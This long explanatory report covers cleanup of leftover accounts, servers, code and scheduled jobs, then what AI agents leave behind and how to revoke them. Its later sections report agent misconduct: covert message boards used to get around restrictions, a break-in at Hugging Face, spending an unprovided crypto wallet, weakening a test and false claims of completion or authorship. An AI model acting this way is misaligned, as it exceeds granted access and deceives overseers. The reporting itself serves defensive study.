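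Even a study that counted only attackers who were former employees with live accounts would not give r. Twenty such attackers could have come from a thousand leftover accounts or from ten million, and the chance of abuse would be far lower in the second case. To estimate r, somebody would also have to count the leftovers that caused no trouble, which organisations are bad at doing.

A single company could hardly measure the chance of abuse from its own experience. If each leftover had a one in 10,000 chance of being abused each month, a company with 1,000 leftovers would expect about one abuse a year and would need more than eight years to see ten. It would also have to notice each one, and NCS missed 19 visits before the worker deleted its servers.

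For servers, a company can often decide without knowing r. If it can reverse a mistaken deletion for $2,000, deleting the server in the example pays for itself in just over two months through saved running costs, even with no risk of abuse. An old key has no running cost, so the only reason to cancel it is the risk of abuse, which nobody has measured. But if the company can restore the key for the same amount, cancelling it pays for itself within about eight months even when the chance of abuse is only one in 100,000 a month.

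## Which remedies have reduced leftovers?

Only one of the remedies mentioned so far has before-and-after figures. At four sites, the share of comatose servers fell from 34 to 8 percent in the year after software showed the owners a list. For two other remedies, the best figure is a count of what an organisation removed, and the rest lack even that. Such a count doesn't show how many leftovers remained, or whether people were creating new ones faster than the remedy removed them.

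The remedies also differ in what an organisation must know before using them. Some work only if somebody has recorded a departure, and others need a complete list of accounts or a map of which programs use which data.

### Matching personnel records against accounts

An organisation that can't rely on managers to report departures can compare its list of employees with its list of accounts that can sign in. An account with no matching employee may belong to a former employee, a contractor the personnel system doesn't cover, or a program.

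USCIS was already building a check like this when DHS OIG published its 2022 audit. DHS OIG reported that the agency expected to finish its improvements to the exit process, which also included quarterly reminders and training for managers, by December 2023. The audit has no figure for their effect because the work was unfinished.

Based on the audit's figures, matching could at most have cut the share of leavers who kept access past the deadline from 33 percent to 5 percent (15 of 297). This assumes it would have supplied a correct notice in time for all 83 late accounts whose notice was missing, late or incorrect. A check every two weeks would miss the 24-hour target, but it could have caught many of the people who kept access for weeks.

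Matching fails when the records are late or inconsistent. An early attempt at the IRS failed because its two lists recorded names differently. An employee number in both lists would avoid this problem. FEMA eventually closed many accounts using payroll and identity card records, but only after those records were updated. Matching also doesn't help with a service account or a server unless somebody has recorded who is responsible for it.

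### Inactivity timers

An inactivity timer can close an account even when no one has recorded that its user left and no one owns the account. USCIS and ICE used such timers as a fallback, but neither audit measured how many more accounts would have stayed open without them.

Activity is a poor guide to whether anyone still needs something. A 90-day inactivity timer would disable the credentials of a program that files a tax return once a year, but it would never stop a nightly job whose results nobody reads. A longer timer would leave the tax program's credentials active but still not stop the job. Timers are best suited to people's accounts, because people usually stop signing in when they stop working.

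### Leases and short-lived credentials

Under a lease, a permission or resource expires at a set time unless someone renews it. For example, a backup program that needs access to a cloud database can request a key that lasts an hour, then request another before the hour is up, instead of storing a permanent key. When an administrator shuts down the program, it stops requesting keys and the last one expires within an hour. Nobody has to remember to revoke it, and any copy left in an old script stops working.

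Leases reverse the usual default by requiring effort to keep something rather than to remove it. GitGuardian's retests of leaked secrets show how long credentials can stay valid without an expiry date. But there is no before-and-after figure for how much leases reduce an organisation's backlog.

Automatic key renewal can keep a leftover running. If the nightly job renews its own key each time it runs, a stolen key becomes less useful, but the job will still run for years after its author leaves. Managed service accounts, which DHS OIG recommended to USCIS, have the same limitation. The directory changes their passwords automatically and prevents people from signing in to them by hand. This would have shut out former staff who remembered a five-year-old password, but it would not have closed an account that no program needed.

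If a person has to approve each renewal, they must regularly decide whether the resource is still worth keeping. But they may forget, and then something useful stops working. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain for about a day. A lease is safest when its expiry causes a small, obvious failure that somebody can quickly reverse.

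### Label, notify, switch off, delete

Netflix rents its servers from Amazon, and its engineers can start new ones without asking anyone. Netflix (2011) introduced Janitor Monkey, a program that searched for unused cloud resources and disposed of them. It had separate rules for each type of resource. According to Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013), a storage volume (a virtual disk) became a candidate for deletion after 30 days detached from any server.

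Janitor Monkey then emailed the owner, who could mark the resource as an exception, delete it at once, or do nothing and let the program delete it two days later. Computerworld's *Netflix open sources Janitor Monkey* quotes the company's engineers as saying the program removed more than 5,000 resources in a year. Netflix did not say how many unused resources it had at the start or how many remained, so the figure shows how much the program removed but not how far it reduced leftovers.

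The method relies on emailing the resource's owner, whose name is often missing. *Method and system for reclaiming unused resources in a networked application environment*, a Netflix patent (Sadhu and Tseitlin, 2015), describes software that infers a likely owner from the resource's characteristics. Netflix's *Swabbie*, which replaced Janitor Monkey, checks each resource again just before deleting it, in case somebody has started using it since the program marked it.

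The American bank Capital One uses a similar open-source program called Cloud Custodian. Walls, in *Automating the Management of the Operational Health of Cloud Accounts at Scale*, a 2019 conference talk, gives an example of a rule for servers:

1. Find running servers that are at least 14 days old and have used less than 1.5 percent of their processor capacity on average over the past 14 days.
2. Leave out the cheapest types of server, and any that belong to a group that grows and shrinks automatically.
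3. Stop the rest, and label each one for deletion in seven days.

Stopping a server before deleting it makes a mistake easy to reverse, but a week's wait is too short for some uses. If a server is used only one day a month, that day has roughly a 23 percent chance of falling within the seven days, so about three times out of four nobody would notice the problem until after the deletion. The waiting period should be longer than the longest normal gap between uses, or the company should keep a copy of the disk after deleting the server.

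Walls also recommends limiting how much one run of a rule can affect, for example to 5 percent of resources, so that a typing error can't shut down the whole bank. The bank is more cautious with live systems than with test systems. It may fix or delete a faulty live resource when somebody creates it, but after an hour it only sends a notice, because other things may depend on the resource by then. When a resource's recorded owner leaves the company, another program changes the record to name a new owner. This could have helped with the departing engineer's test server, because a colleague would have received the warnings.

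The rule's exception for cheap servers makes sense if the goal is to save money, since removing each one saves little. But a small forgotten server can be as useful to an intruder as a large one, so a company that wants to reduce its security risk would need a different rule. The talk gives no figures for money saved or for the number of leftovers before and after.

Cloud providers now sell similar features. In a 2026 post, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to start with tools that only analyse costs, then approve each change themselves, and automate later. Its tool can skip disks with a particular label, and it copies each disk before deleting it. These are sensible precautions, but AWS doesn't report how much customers' waste fell.

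### Deleting the children with the parent

Kubernetes, a widely used program for running other programs across a group of servers, records what created what. A user who wants three copies of a web server creates an object called a deployment. Kubernetes then creates the copies and links each one to the deployment through an intermediate object. If the user deletes the deployment, Kubernetes follows the links and deletes the copies too.

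A job that runs once and finishes needs a different rule, because people might never delete it. Users can set a time limit, such as one hour after the job finishes, and Kubernetes will then delete the job and whatever it created inside the system. A finished job with no time limit stays until somebody deletes it, unless another object manages it.

These rules cover only what Kubernetes has recorded. If a job creates a database in another cloud service, deleting the job doesn't delete the database. Deletion can also get stuck. An object can be marked so that Kubernetes won't delete it until another program has cleaned up after it. If an administrator has already removed that program, the object remains indefinitely. When a user deletes the programs that run a database inside Kubernetes, the database's disks are kept by default, because losing data is much worse than paying for a disk.

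No before-and-after figure shows how many leftovers these rules prevent. But they have a clear advantage over an inventory compiled later, because the software records the link at creation, when it can't be in doubt.

### The systemd dispute

In May 2016 the developers of systemd, which starts and supervises other programs on most versions of Linux, applied a similar idea to login sessions. Until then, when a user logged out, their remaining programs typically received a "hang up" signal, which a program could ignore. Some programs kept running because of faults, but screen and tmux, among others, did so on purpose, so that an administrator could start a long job on a remote server, disconnect, and return to it the next day.

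Version 230 of systemd changed the default for the KillUserProcesses setting from "no" to "yes". systemd already tracked every program that came from a login, even if the program had detached itself from the user's window. Under the new default, it stopped all of them when the user logged out, by force if necessary. To keep a job running, the user had to start it with a special command and turn on a setting called lingering, according to the release note reproduced in *systemd 230 change* (Martinet, 2016). Administrators could also restore the old default.

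The developers had good reasons. *KillUserProcesses=yes by default*, a proposal by systemd developer Zbigniew Jędrzejewski-Szmek for the Fedora version of Linux, lists the harm leftover programs did. They used memory and processor time, kept other services running, and could hold on to the sound card, leaving the next user without sound. They could also delay a shutdown by up to 90 seconds, according to *Debian fell over* (2016), a post by the makers of siduction, another version of Linux.

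Lennart Poettering, who leads the systemd project, also argued on a Fedora mailing list in June 2016 that ending all of a user's programs at logout would prevent an employee from running programs on a machine long after leaving the company. Another participant replied that malicious software could use the special command too, so the change would stop only programs that weren't designed to keep running after logout.

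Dominique Martinet, who managed thousands of servers at a French research organisation, raised the first objection on Fedora's list on 27 May. Martinet expected to have to change the setting on all of them, and thought ordinary users would neither read the release note nor guess why their overnight jobs had disappeared. Guus Sliepen made the same complaint about screen and tmux in a report to Debian, another version of Linux, according to WLUG, a Linux users' group.

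Participants on Fedora's list disagreed about who should have to adapt. Chris Adams wanted the developers to get screen and tmux updated so that these programs could announce that they were meant to survive, before changing the default. Paul Wouters wanted the faulty programs repaired, since systemd "is not capable of interpreting the user's intent". He also predicted that badly written programs would start asking for exemptions, which would bring the leftovers back. Jędrzejewski-Szmek answered that repairing programs one at a time was hopeless because another would always misbehave.

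Most of the organisations that distribute Linux sided with the objectors, at least for the time being:

- **Debian** restored the old default on 29 May, in a change by Pitt (2016), in *Re-disable logind's KillUserProcesses option by default*.
- **Gentoo** did so on the same day. Gilbert (2016), in *Disable KillUserProcesses by default*, gave the reason as preventing "an influx of complaints" from users of tmux and screen.
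- **Fedora** took longer. A proposal to its steering committee, recorded by Fedora, insisted that such a change go through the normal approval process. On 8 June the old default returned in Jędrzejewski-Szmek (2016), in *Disable KillUserProcesses for now*, so the person who undid the change was one of its main defenders. He made a formal proposal in July, but one response in the committee's record at Fedora (2016) asked it to leave out the server edition at least. Red Hat Bugzilla's *KillUserProcesses=yes by default* (2016) records that Fedora postponed the change in September.
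- **Arch Linux** also had the setting off by default in 2017, according to Arch Linux's *tmux user service exits on detach/logout* (2017).
- **siduction**, which is aimed at desktop users, chose to keep the cleanup on and called Debian's decision wrong.

The systemd project itself kept the new default, and Linux From Scratch, a guide to building a Linux system by hand, still described it years later. In Debian's *Session logout doesn't TERMinate all processes* (2018), developers were still discussing desktop programs that survived logout, and whether to fix the desktop or change screen and tmux.

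The developers had provided ways to opt out, but users had to know about them before losing a running job. A gentler method might have caused less trouble. A reader of LWN, a Linux news site, argued in a comment that systemd should have sent the old hang-up signal, which screen and tmux already ignored. But any faulty program that ignored the signal would also have kept running. Another reader, in LWN's *Comments on "Distributors ponder a systemd change"* (2016), pointed out that a user may want a program to last until they close a window, until they end one session, until they end all their sessions, or indefinitely. Whether a program ignores a signal isn't enough to distinguish these four cases.

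Nobody published a count of the leftovers that the change removed or the jobs it destroyed, so the dispute is evidence about which defaults people will accept. It also shows why it matters which event triggers cleanup. Someone who deletes a Kubernetes deployment almost certainly wants its copies gone, but someone who logs out for the night may want their jobs to keep running.

### Deleting what nothing uses

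Google and Meta have gone furthest in removing leftovers automatically, by working out which code and data other programs still use. Norman (2023) describes Google's system, Sensenmann. Google's internal programs log each run, and if a program hasn't run for a long time, Sensenmann proposes deleting it and any shared code that only it used.

Automated tests can make unused code look used, because Google's systems keep testing code that no real program uses. If a test counted as use, Sensenmann could delete only untested code. It therefore treats a piece of code and its test as a unit, and deletes both when nothing else needs them. Meta's system similarly ignores traffic from backup software when it checks whether anybody reads a dataset. Both companies address this weakness of inactivity timers by deciding which kinds of activity count as use.

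Sensenmann makes more than 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5 percent of Google's C++ code. Engineers review the proposed deletions and can list exceptions, such as example programs not meant to be run. Norman says that feedback is more often negative than positive, and that some engineers need reassurance that they can undo a deletion. Google estimates that Sensenmann has paid for itself tens of times over in saved maintenance, but Norman does not show the calculation.

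Meta's system also deletes data, which is harder to restore than code. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) explains the steps:

1. The system checks that no code refers to a type of data, such as a database table, and that no live program reads it.
2. It notifies the responsible team and waits for objections.
3. It blocks all reading and writing, so that any program that still needs the data fails while the data still exists.
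4. After a further wait, it deletes the data. Many of Meta's systems keep backups for a time in case this was a mistake.

Meta's system deletes the data if the team ignores the notice, whereas in the access reviews that Bauer and colleagues described, everyone kept their access if the manager ignored the list. Deleting without a reply is reasonable only because the system has already checked for use and the block gives people a second warning.

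In one year, Meta's cleanup system removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 storage systems, or about 35,000 a day. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) reports that the system also deleted more than 100 million lines of code over five years, in over 370,000 changes. The abstract of the research paper *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) seems to attribute 104 million lines to a single year, but Meta's own posts repeatedly give five years for the code. None of these sources reports how much unused code or data remained.

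Meta's system for finding dead code used to check each piece of code separately for references to it, so two abandoned pieces that referred to each other both seemed to be in use. When Meta began analysing all the references together, it removed nearly 50 percent more dead code from one of its largest collections.

The order of deletion matters as well. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) explains that when the company closes a product, it has to remove the phone app first, then the server code that handled the app's requests, and the data last. If engineers delete the data while the code is still running, the code may create new data that they then have to delete.

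A single forgotten reference can block deletion. If an engineer once wrote a script to inspect a table, the system keeps the table as long as the script exists. Meta also acknowledges that incorrect deletions of code have sometimes reached its live products, but doesn't say how often. Some decisions still need a person. Software can detect that a closed product receives one request a day, but someone at the company has to decide whether to keep answering it.

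Few organisations could copy this method in full. Google keeps most of its code in one searchable collection, while a typical company has scripts on laptops, automations in office tools and supplier-built connections. AI models might help smaller companies trace what depends on what, but they are still unreliable at it. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put old code back into 34 popular software projects in ways that broke existing tests, then asked seven models to remove it. The average task involved 257 lines across about 16 files.

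The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, deleted 76 percent of the old lines on average but completely fixed only 23 percent of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues did not test models from Anthropic or Google. In one case, a model deleted a function that the software still needed and then wrote its own test, which checked only that the function was gone. When three models repeated 40 of the tasks without being explicitly asked to clean up, the share of old lines they deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points.

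Ordinary tests often fail to reveal what a model has left behind. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) examined 69 programming tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the human developer's solution. Thirty-four percent of the models' attempts that passed the original tests still contained code that the developer had removed. Some of these may have been acceptable alternatives, but a company relying on the tests could not tell which.

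### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Needs an end event? | Needs a known owner? | Needs a complete inventory? | Best published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching personnel records | Yes, in the personnel system | Yes | Yes, of accounts | None before and after |
| Inactivity timer | No | No | No, but covers only systems that record use | None before and after |
| Lease | No | Only if a person must renew it | No, if it applies from creation | None before and after |
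| Label, notify, switch off, delete | No | Yes, for the notice | Yes, of cloud resources | Over 5,000 resources deleted in a year at Netflix |
| Deletion with the parent | Yes, deletion of the parent or completion of the job | No | No, only recorded links | None before and after |
| Dependency analysis | No | No, though a team should get notice | Yes, of code, data and use | Nearly 5 percent of C++ code deleted at Google |

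All the figures in the last column come from the companies that built the tools. The counts are credible because a company can easily log its own deletions, but nobody outside those companies has checked how many deletions were mistakes.

Several of these remedies would not catch the departing engineer's nightly job, which copies the sales database. Matching would miss it because it runs under a service account, and a timer would never trigger because the job runs every night. A self-renewing lease would keep it going. A label with the engineer's name would alert a manager to the job on the engineer's last day, if someone had added the label when the job began. Dependency analysis could show that nobody had opened the copy for a year, but only if the company recorded who read it and ignored the job's own activity.

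## What do AI agents leave behind today?

An AI agent can write a job like the engineer's nightly copy in seconds, and the agent itself may also be left running. These two problems need separate evidence. Evidence about orphaned agents comes mostly from surveys, while evidence about the things agents create comes from product documentation, a few incidents and laboratory tests.

### Agents that nobody is responsible for

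In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, asked 418 IT and security professionals how their organisations manage agents. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 82 percent had discovered "shadow" agents, which the organisation had not known about, in the past year. Only 21 percent had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19 percent were highly confident that they fully retired them. Organisations took more care when agents started work, with 59 percent clearly documenting what their agents were for and 68 percent reviewing their permissions.

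Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells software for finding and managing non-human identities, so it benefits from alarming answers. The 82 percent includes every respondent who found an unknown agent during the year, whether they found one or 500, although 41 percent said it had happened more than once, according to the payments news site The Paypers. An unknown agent isn't necessarily orphaned, since an employee may have built it last week and use it every day without having told the security team. And a company with no formal process may still switch its agents off. These uncertainties matter more than the sampling error, which would be about four percentage points for a random sample of this size.

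The survey is better evidence that confidence is a poor guide to whether organizations know about all their agents. Sixty-eight percent of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, and 82 percent had discovered unknown ones, so at least half must have been in both groups. Some of those respondents may have felt confident because they had just searched for and found the missing agents.

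Okta, the sign-in company whose breach exposed Cloudflare's credentials, commissioned a survey of executives and office workers. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the 292 executives were confident that their organisation could see which AI tools were in use, while 52 percent of the 492 office workers had used such tools without approval. These workers had all used AI in the previous three months, so the share among employees in general is probably lower. The question also covered chatbots, which usually leave nothing running. Only 34 percent of the executives said their organisation always applied the same security controls to agents as to human staff. Judging by the federal audits, applying the same controls would still leave a lot of access open.

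In a survey the Alliance also ran with Aembit, a company that sells access control for software, 68 percent of the 228 respondents said their organisation could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. This matters for offboarding because an agent may work through its owner's account. If the owner leaves and the agent keeps signing in every night, an inactivity timer will never close the account. An administrator can close it by hand, but that may stop an agent that colleagues rely on.

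These surveys indicate only that agents have often surprised security staff and that few organisations have a formal procedure for retiring them. None of the surveys counted orphaned agents, though articles on the subject sometimes give a rate anyway. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit*, an essay by a software practitioner, repeats a claim that 91 percent of former employees' tokens stay active after offboarding, but does not explain who counted them or where. That rate would be worse than the one for network accounts at ICE, the worst of the four agencies.

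### What one coding task can leave running

The engineer's agent, which had to test a new version of the billing program, shows how leftovers build up even when everything goes to plan. In more detail, its work might go like this:

1. The agent starts a copy of the billing program on the engineer's laptop. This copy is a child process, meaning a program that another program has started.
2. It rents a test server and creates a database there, with a key to open it.
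3. It starts a sub-agent to write test invoices, and gives it an access token for the company's code store.
4. It puts 500 test invoices in a queue, a waiting list from which another program takes messages and sends them.
5. It registers a callback with the payment company, whose system will then notify the test server whenever a payment goes through.
6. It schedules an hourly check that the test server is responding.
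7. The tests pass, the agent reports that the task is complete, and its own process ends.

The last step does not remove anything the agent made in the first six. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists child processes, delegated credentials, queue records, timers, cron entries and callbacks among the things that can preserve an agent's authority after its process ends.

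| Leftover | What happens after the agent finishes | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Child process | It uses the laptop's memory until someone stops it or restarts the laptop | The engineer, if the laptop slows down |
| Test server and database | They keep running and costing money | Whoever reads the bill |
| Database key | It still opens the database | Nobody |
| Sub-agent | It may keep working if nothing stops it | Whoever pays for its use of the language model |
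| Sub-agent's access token | It opens the code store until it expires or someone revokes it | Nobody |
| Queued invoices | Another program sends them | Customers, if the test used real addresses |
| Callback | The payment company keeps sending notices to the test server | Nobody |
| Hourly check | It runs every hour | Nobody, until the server stops responding |

Removing only some of these can make matters worse. If an administrator deletes the server but forgets the callback, payment notices will keep going to the server's old address, which the cloud provider may give to another customer. The Penn State researchers received other people's financial data this way. If the hourly check keeps running after the server is gone, it will report a fault, and a colleague may start the server again to fix it.

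Queued invoices are the hardest leftovers to catch because they need no further action from the agent. Zhu and Wang describe a case where someone cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process end, but another program still acts on a message that was already in the queue.

### Schedules that agents set up

Some agents now have built-in features for scheduling jobs. Claude Code, the coding agent Grigorev was using when he lost his database, has three.

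The simplest kind of scheduled task repeats an instruction while a session is open. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* suggests using it to watch a long build or check on a proposed code change. These recurring tasks normally disappear when the session ends. They also delete themselves seven days after creation, following one last run, according to rickhigh's June 2026 guide, *Claude Code*. The limit was three days in March, when *Claude Code Deep Dive* (the-gigi, 2026) described it as a safety net for tasks that people set up and forget. A one-time reminder deletes itself after it runs.

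The limit works like a lease, and it applies even if nobody thinks about cleanup. The longer limit suits work that takes a week, but it also lets a forgotten task run for four more days.

A loop that runs at fixed intervals continues until the user stops it or the seven days are up. In a "self-paced" loop, the agent chooses when to run next and can also end the loop once it judges the task complete. Anthropic explains that if a user detaches from a session running in the background, a self-paced loop continues unless the user stops it first. Linux users and the developers of systemd disagreed over a similar question, whether leaving a session should stop the processes started in it.

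The other two features make schedules last longer. Desktop tasks run on the user's computer without an open session. Cloud tasks, which Anthropic has also called routines, run on the company's servers, and Anthropic recommends them for work that should run reliably without the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, a routine comes with access to the user's code repositories and connected services. It can start at a set time or when another program calls it using the routine's own web address and access token.

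| Schedule | Runs on | Needs the user's computer on? | Survives a restart? | Deletes itself after seven days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session task | User's computer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Desktop task | User's computer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloud routine | Anthropic's servers | No | Yes | No |

The automatic limit therefore covers the schedules that were least likely to last anyway. Session and desktop tasks stop when the departing engineer returns the laptop and somebody switches it off, but a cloud routine can continue. It works through the engineer's connections, so what it can still do depends on which of them the company closes. The company also has to revoke the routine's access token.

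An agent with command-line access may also add a job to the computer's ordinary cron list, where jobs have no expiry date. The essay on tianpan.co describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a reminder every Tuesday to check a connection between two systems. Six months later, the user has changed teams and the company has retired the connection, but the job still runs every week, using a key that no longer works and posting to a chat channel that nobody reads.

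Someone who sets up such a job by hand has to learn where it is stored, while someone who asks an agent for it may see only a confirmation. According to the essay, agents probably couldn't solve the problem by asking for an end date, because people who want a weekly reminder rarely know when they will stop wanting it. This is a reason to make jobs expire automatically, with a warning, although even that will sometimes stop a job somebody needs.

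### A $6,531 bill in about a day

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the kind of equipment that connects the internet. On 9 May 2026, an account that introduced itself as a friendly AI agent asked to join the network and index it. Lan Tian, a member, recorded what followed in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The agent's operator had given it a key to Amazon's cloud that would expire the following week, and had set the expiry as the deadline.

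The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each and other equipment to distribute the traffic, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. Members of the network estimated that one small server at $5 a month could have done the job. The agent then applied its setup template repeatedly, creating duplicates each time. The operator noticed about a day later, when Amazon charged $6,531.30 to their card. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

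At $20 a month, the forgotten server in the earlier example would take 27 years to cost as much as the original bill. A company that checks its cloud bill every month will find a forgotten server before it has wasted much money, but a monthly check is far too slow for an agent that repeats a mistake. Amazon's budget alerts may also be too slow. Kelly, who writes for a company that sells controls for agents, points out that Amazon updates the figures behind the alerts no more than three times a day. Amazon's activity log, by contrast, shows a new server within minutes.

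The key's expiry date didn't help either. It was days away when the money was spent, and the key expiring would not have stopped servers that were already running.

The duplicates were waste while the agent was running, and would have become leftovers if the operator had stopped the agent without removing them. Kelly notes that the costs come from the operator's own reports, which Lan Tian relayed, and that outsiders don't know whether the operator had set up alerts. Lan Tian also describes attempts to waste the agent's traffic, so the agent's decisions may not explain the whole bill.

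Lan Tian's account also describes a less dramatic and probably more typical case. About two months earlier, a different agent had correctly submitted a request to register a network with DN42, but the network never connected. If the registry's volunteers accepted the request and nobody has withdrawn it since, the entry is left over from a project that never got going. It costs the agent's operator nothing, so no card charge will alert them to it.

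InfoQ also reports that attackers, rather than an agent, ran up a $14,000 charge in a single day at a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month. The attackers took access keys from one of the agency's servers and used them to run AI models. The team had reused these keys for a chatbot experiment, and the keys allowed full access to Amazon's AI model service. A thief has to set up and hide servers to make money from ordinary cloud keys, but can resell access to AI models immediately. The chance of abuse and the likely harm are therefore both higher for a forgotten key that can run AI models, which is the kind agents need to work.

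### Leftovers that other agents used

A file an employee forgets on a shared server usually does no harm unless it contains something like a password. For agents, a forgotten file can also act as a memory and change what later agents do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened on one of the company's internal servers.

OpenAI had meant many of its agents to work in isolation from one another, but they all had access to the same server. In May 2026, during a training run, an agent left a note there asking other agents about a missing file. Other agents found notes on the server and added their own, including information that helped them get around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI found that such exchanges often began when one agent left a note or file somewhere, usually as a memory for itself.

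Resetting an agent's own workspace can't remove a note from a server that every agent shares. OpenAI erased the notes in early July, but only as a side effect of rebuilding the server after an outage. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI's security monitoring did not issue an alert until 19 July.

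Agents also used things that people had left accessible. During the same incident, one agent collected 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed publicly. In a separate test on 26 June, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". An agent that reasons this way could treat any orphaned account or server as free to use.

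OpenAI discovered the payment in September, more than two months later. By 16 October the company had published 19 incidents of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The four it added that week had all happened in June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September.

Some of the delay between an incident and its publication comes after the company has found out about it. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board, but only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said the industry had no standard for disclosing such events, and on 16 September it published its own, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports. Other incidents, including the payment, were published late because OpenAI itself learned of them late.

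These incidents involved misconduct. Companies have strong reasons to look for that, and OpenAI could search written records of its models' reasoning. An idle test server doesn't break any rules, so it could easily go unnoticed for longer.

### Starting from another agent's work

An agent may have to continue from what an earlier agent left, even if nobody planned a handover. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this. They had three inexpensive models attempt programming tasks and kept 198 cases in which the model reported the work as complete but the result failed hidden tests. They then gave five other agents the original request and the files or machine as the first agent had left them, without telling them that the earlier attempt had failed.

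All five did much worse than when they started the same tasks from scratch. In 165 of the cases the earlier agent had changed a collection of program code, with these results:

| Agent | Success from scratch | Success from earlier work | Failed attempts that ended with exactly the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |
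| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |

The earlier work was nearly right, which seems to have been part of the problem. In the median case it already passed 98.4 percent of the hidden tests. Every agent inspected the earlier changes, and none discarded them and started again, though they were free to. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agents judged what remained to be done by the existing work instead of the request. In one case Gemini-3.8-Flash looked through the changes, ran the available tests and submitted without editing a file, then reported that it had written the software itself.

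In the other 33 cases, the agents inherited a whole machine, sometimes with extra software installed or virtual machines still running. Their success rates fell here too, by 21 to 35 percentage points.

If a new agent asked to clean up after an old one shows the same bias, it may mistake a forgotten test server for part of the intended setup and leave it running. The experiment makes this plausible but did not test it, because it used ordinary programming tasks whose success did not depend on removing leftovers. Li and colleagues did not test Anthropic's models or OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra, and stronger models might check more carefully.

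A handover note may not be a reliable remedy. Li and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which giving agents more information about a failed attempt sometimes made their results worse.

In each of the 198 collected cases, an agent had reported that it was finished when it was not, which also points to a weakness in using task completion as an end event. If such a report automatically triggers teardown, the teardown may delete a database that the unfinished work still needs. If the report triggers nothing, the database stays after the work is done.

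### No count of failed cleanups

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how often agents fail to remove what they create. The essay on tianpan.co similarly complains that agents' makers celebrate what their products do, but that nobody tests whether an agent deletes its own outdated output six months later.

The closest measurement concerns agents that a user interrupts. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested whether cancelling a task really stopped it in several frameworks, the software kits used to build agents. In some set-ups, a tool that the agent had already started kept running and took effect after the cancellation. The same tool could stop cleanly or keep running depending on the programming language and how the framework ran it, which the person pressing "stop" would not normally know. This is one way leftovers arise, but the study used arranged test situations, so the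 results don't measure how often it happens in daily use. They also don't cover agents that finish normally.

Li and colleagues came close to having the right data for finished tasks. For their whole-machine cases, they saved the machine's state, including running programs, but they measured the next agent's success and did not count what the first agent had left. Their sample also includes only failed work, so it would be a poor basis for a general rate. The tests in which models removed old code measured leftovers in files, and a model that is good at deleting old code may still leave a server running.

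A direct test of what agents leave behind would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could list everything in a cloud account, give an agent a task there, and list everything again after the agent reports that it has finished. Anything new that isn't part of the requested result is a leftover. Researchers would need to check the account again a week later for jobs that create more leftovers, and search outside it for callbacks and tokens held by other companies. They would also have to count what the agent wrongly deleted, because an agent could get a perfect score on leftovers by deleting everything, and agents have already destroyed live databases.

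## What would it take to remove an AI agent completely?

To remove the engineer's billing agent, an administrator might cancel its task, revoke its access token and check that its process had ended. Even if all three steps succeeded, the 500 test invoices in the queue would still go out. In Zhu and Wang's example, the agent has also made a reservation with an outside provider, and the program that picks up the queued message completes the reservation.

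Each check is accurate but covers only part of the removal. A successful reply to a cancellation request confirms only that a system accepted it, and two widely used agent protocols don't guarantee that an attempted cancellation will succeed. Revoking a token doesn't affect other credentials the agent obtained with it, or jobs a provider has already accepted. A process that has ended may have started work elsewhere. In 2026, *Stop Means Stop* reported tests of agent frameworks in which actions took effect after cancellation.

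Cleanup after people and projects has failed mainly because nothing signalled that the work was over, nobody owned what was left, the list of things to remove was incomplete, or something still referred to a deleted resource. Researchers, standards groups and Microsoft have proposed ways to remove agents, but each proposal leaves at least one of these problems unsolved.

### Proving that an agent can do nothing more

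Zhu and Wang's procedure withdraws one grant of authority, which they call a root. For the billing agent, the root is the engineer's permission to test the new version of the program. The agent's tokens, sub-agent and hourly check all depend on it. The procedure has five steps:

1. A central record marks the permission as retired. At the same moment, it fixes a list of the systems where the agent's work could still have an effect, and a list of the messages already sent between them.
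2. The service that issues credentials stops creating, extending or passing on any that depend on the retired permission, so the agent can't give a new sub-agent access.
3. Each provider on the list installs a block, or fence, that refuses any later action under the retired permission. If the provider accepted an action before installing the fence, the action stands and the provider issues a receipt for it.
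4. The providers account for every message in transit. Each message must end in exactly one way: the receiving system accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it expires.
5. A checking program combines the providers' reports and returns one of three answers: finished, not finished, or cannot tell.

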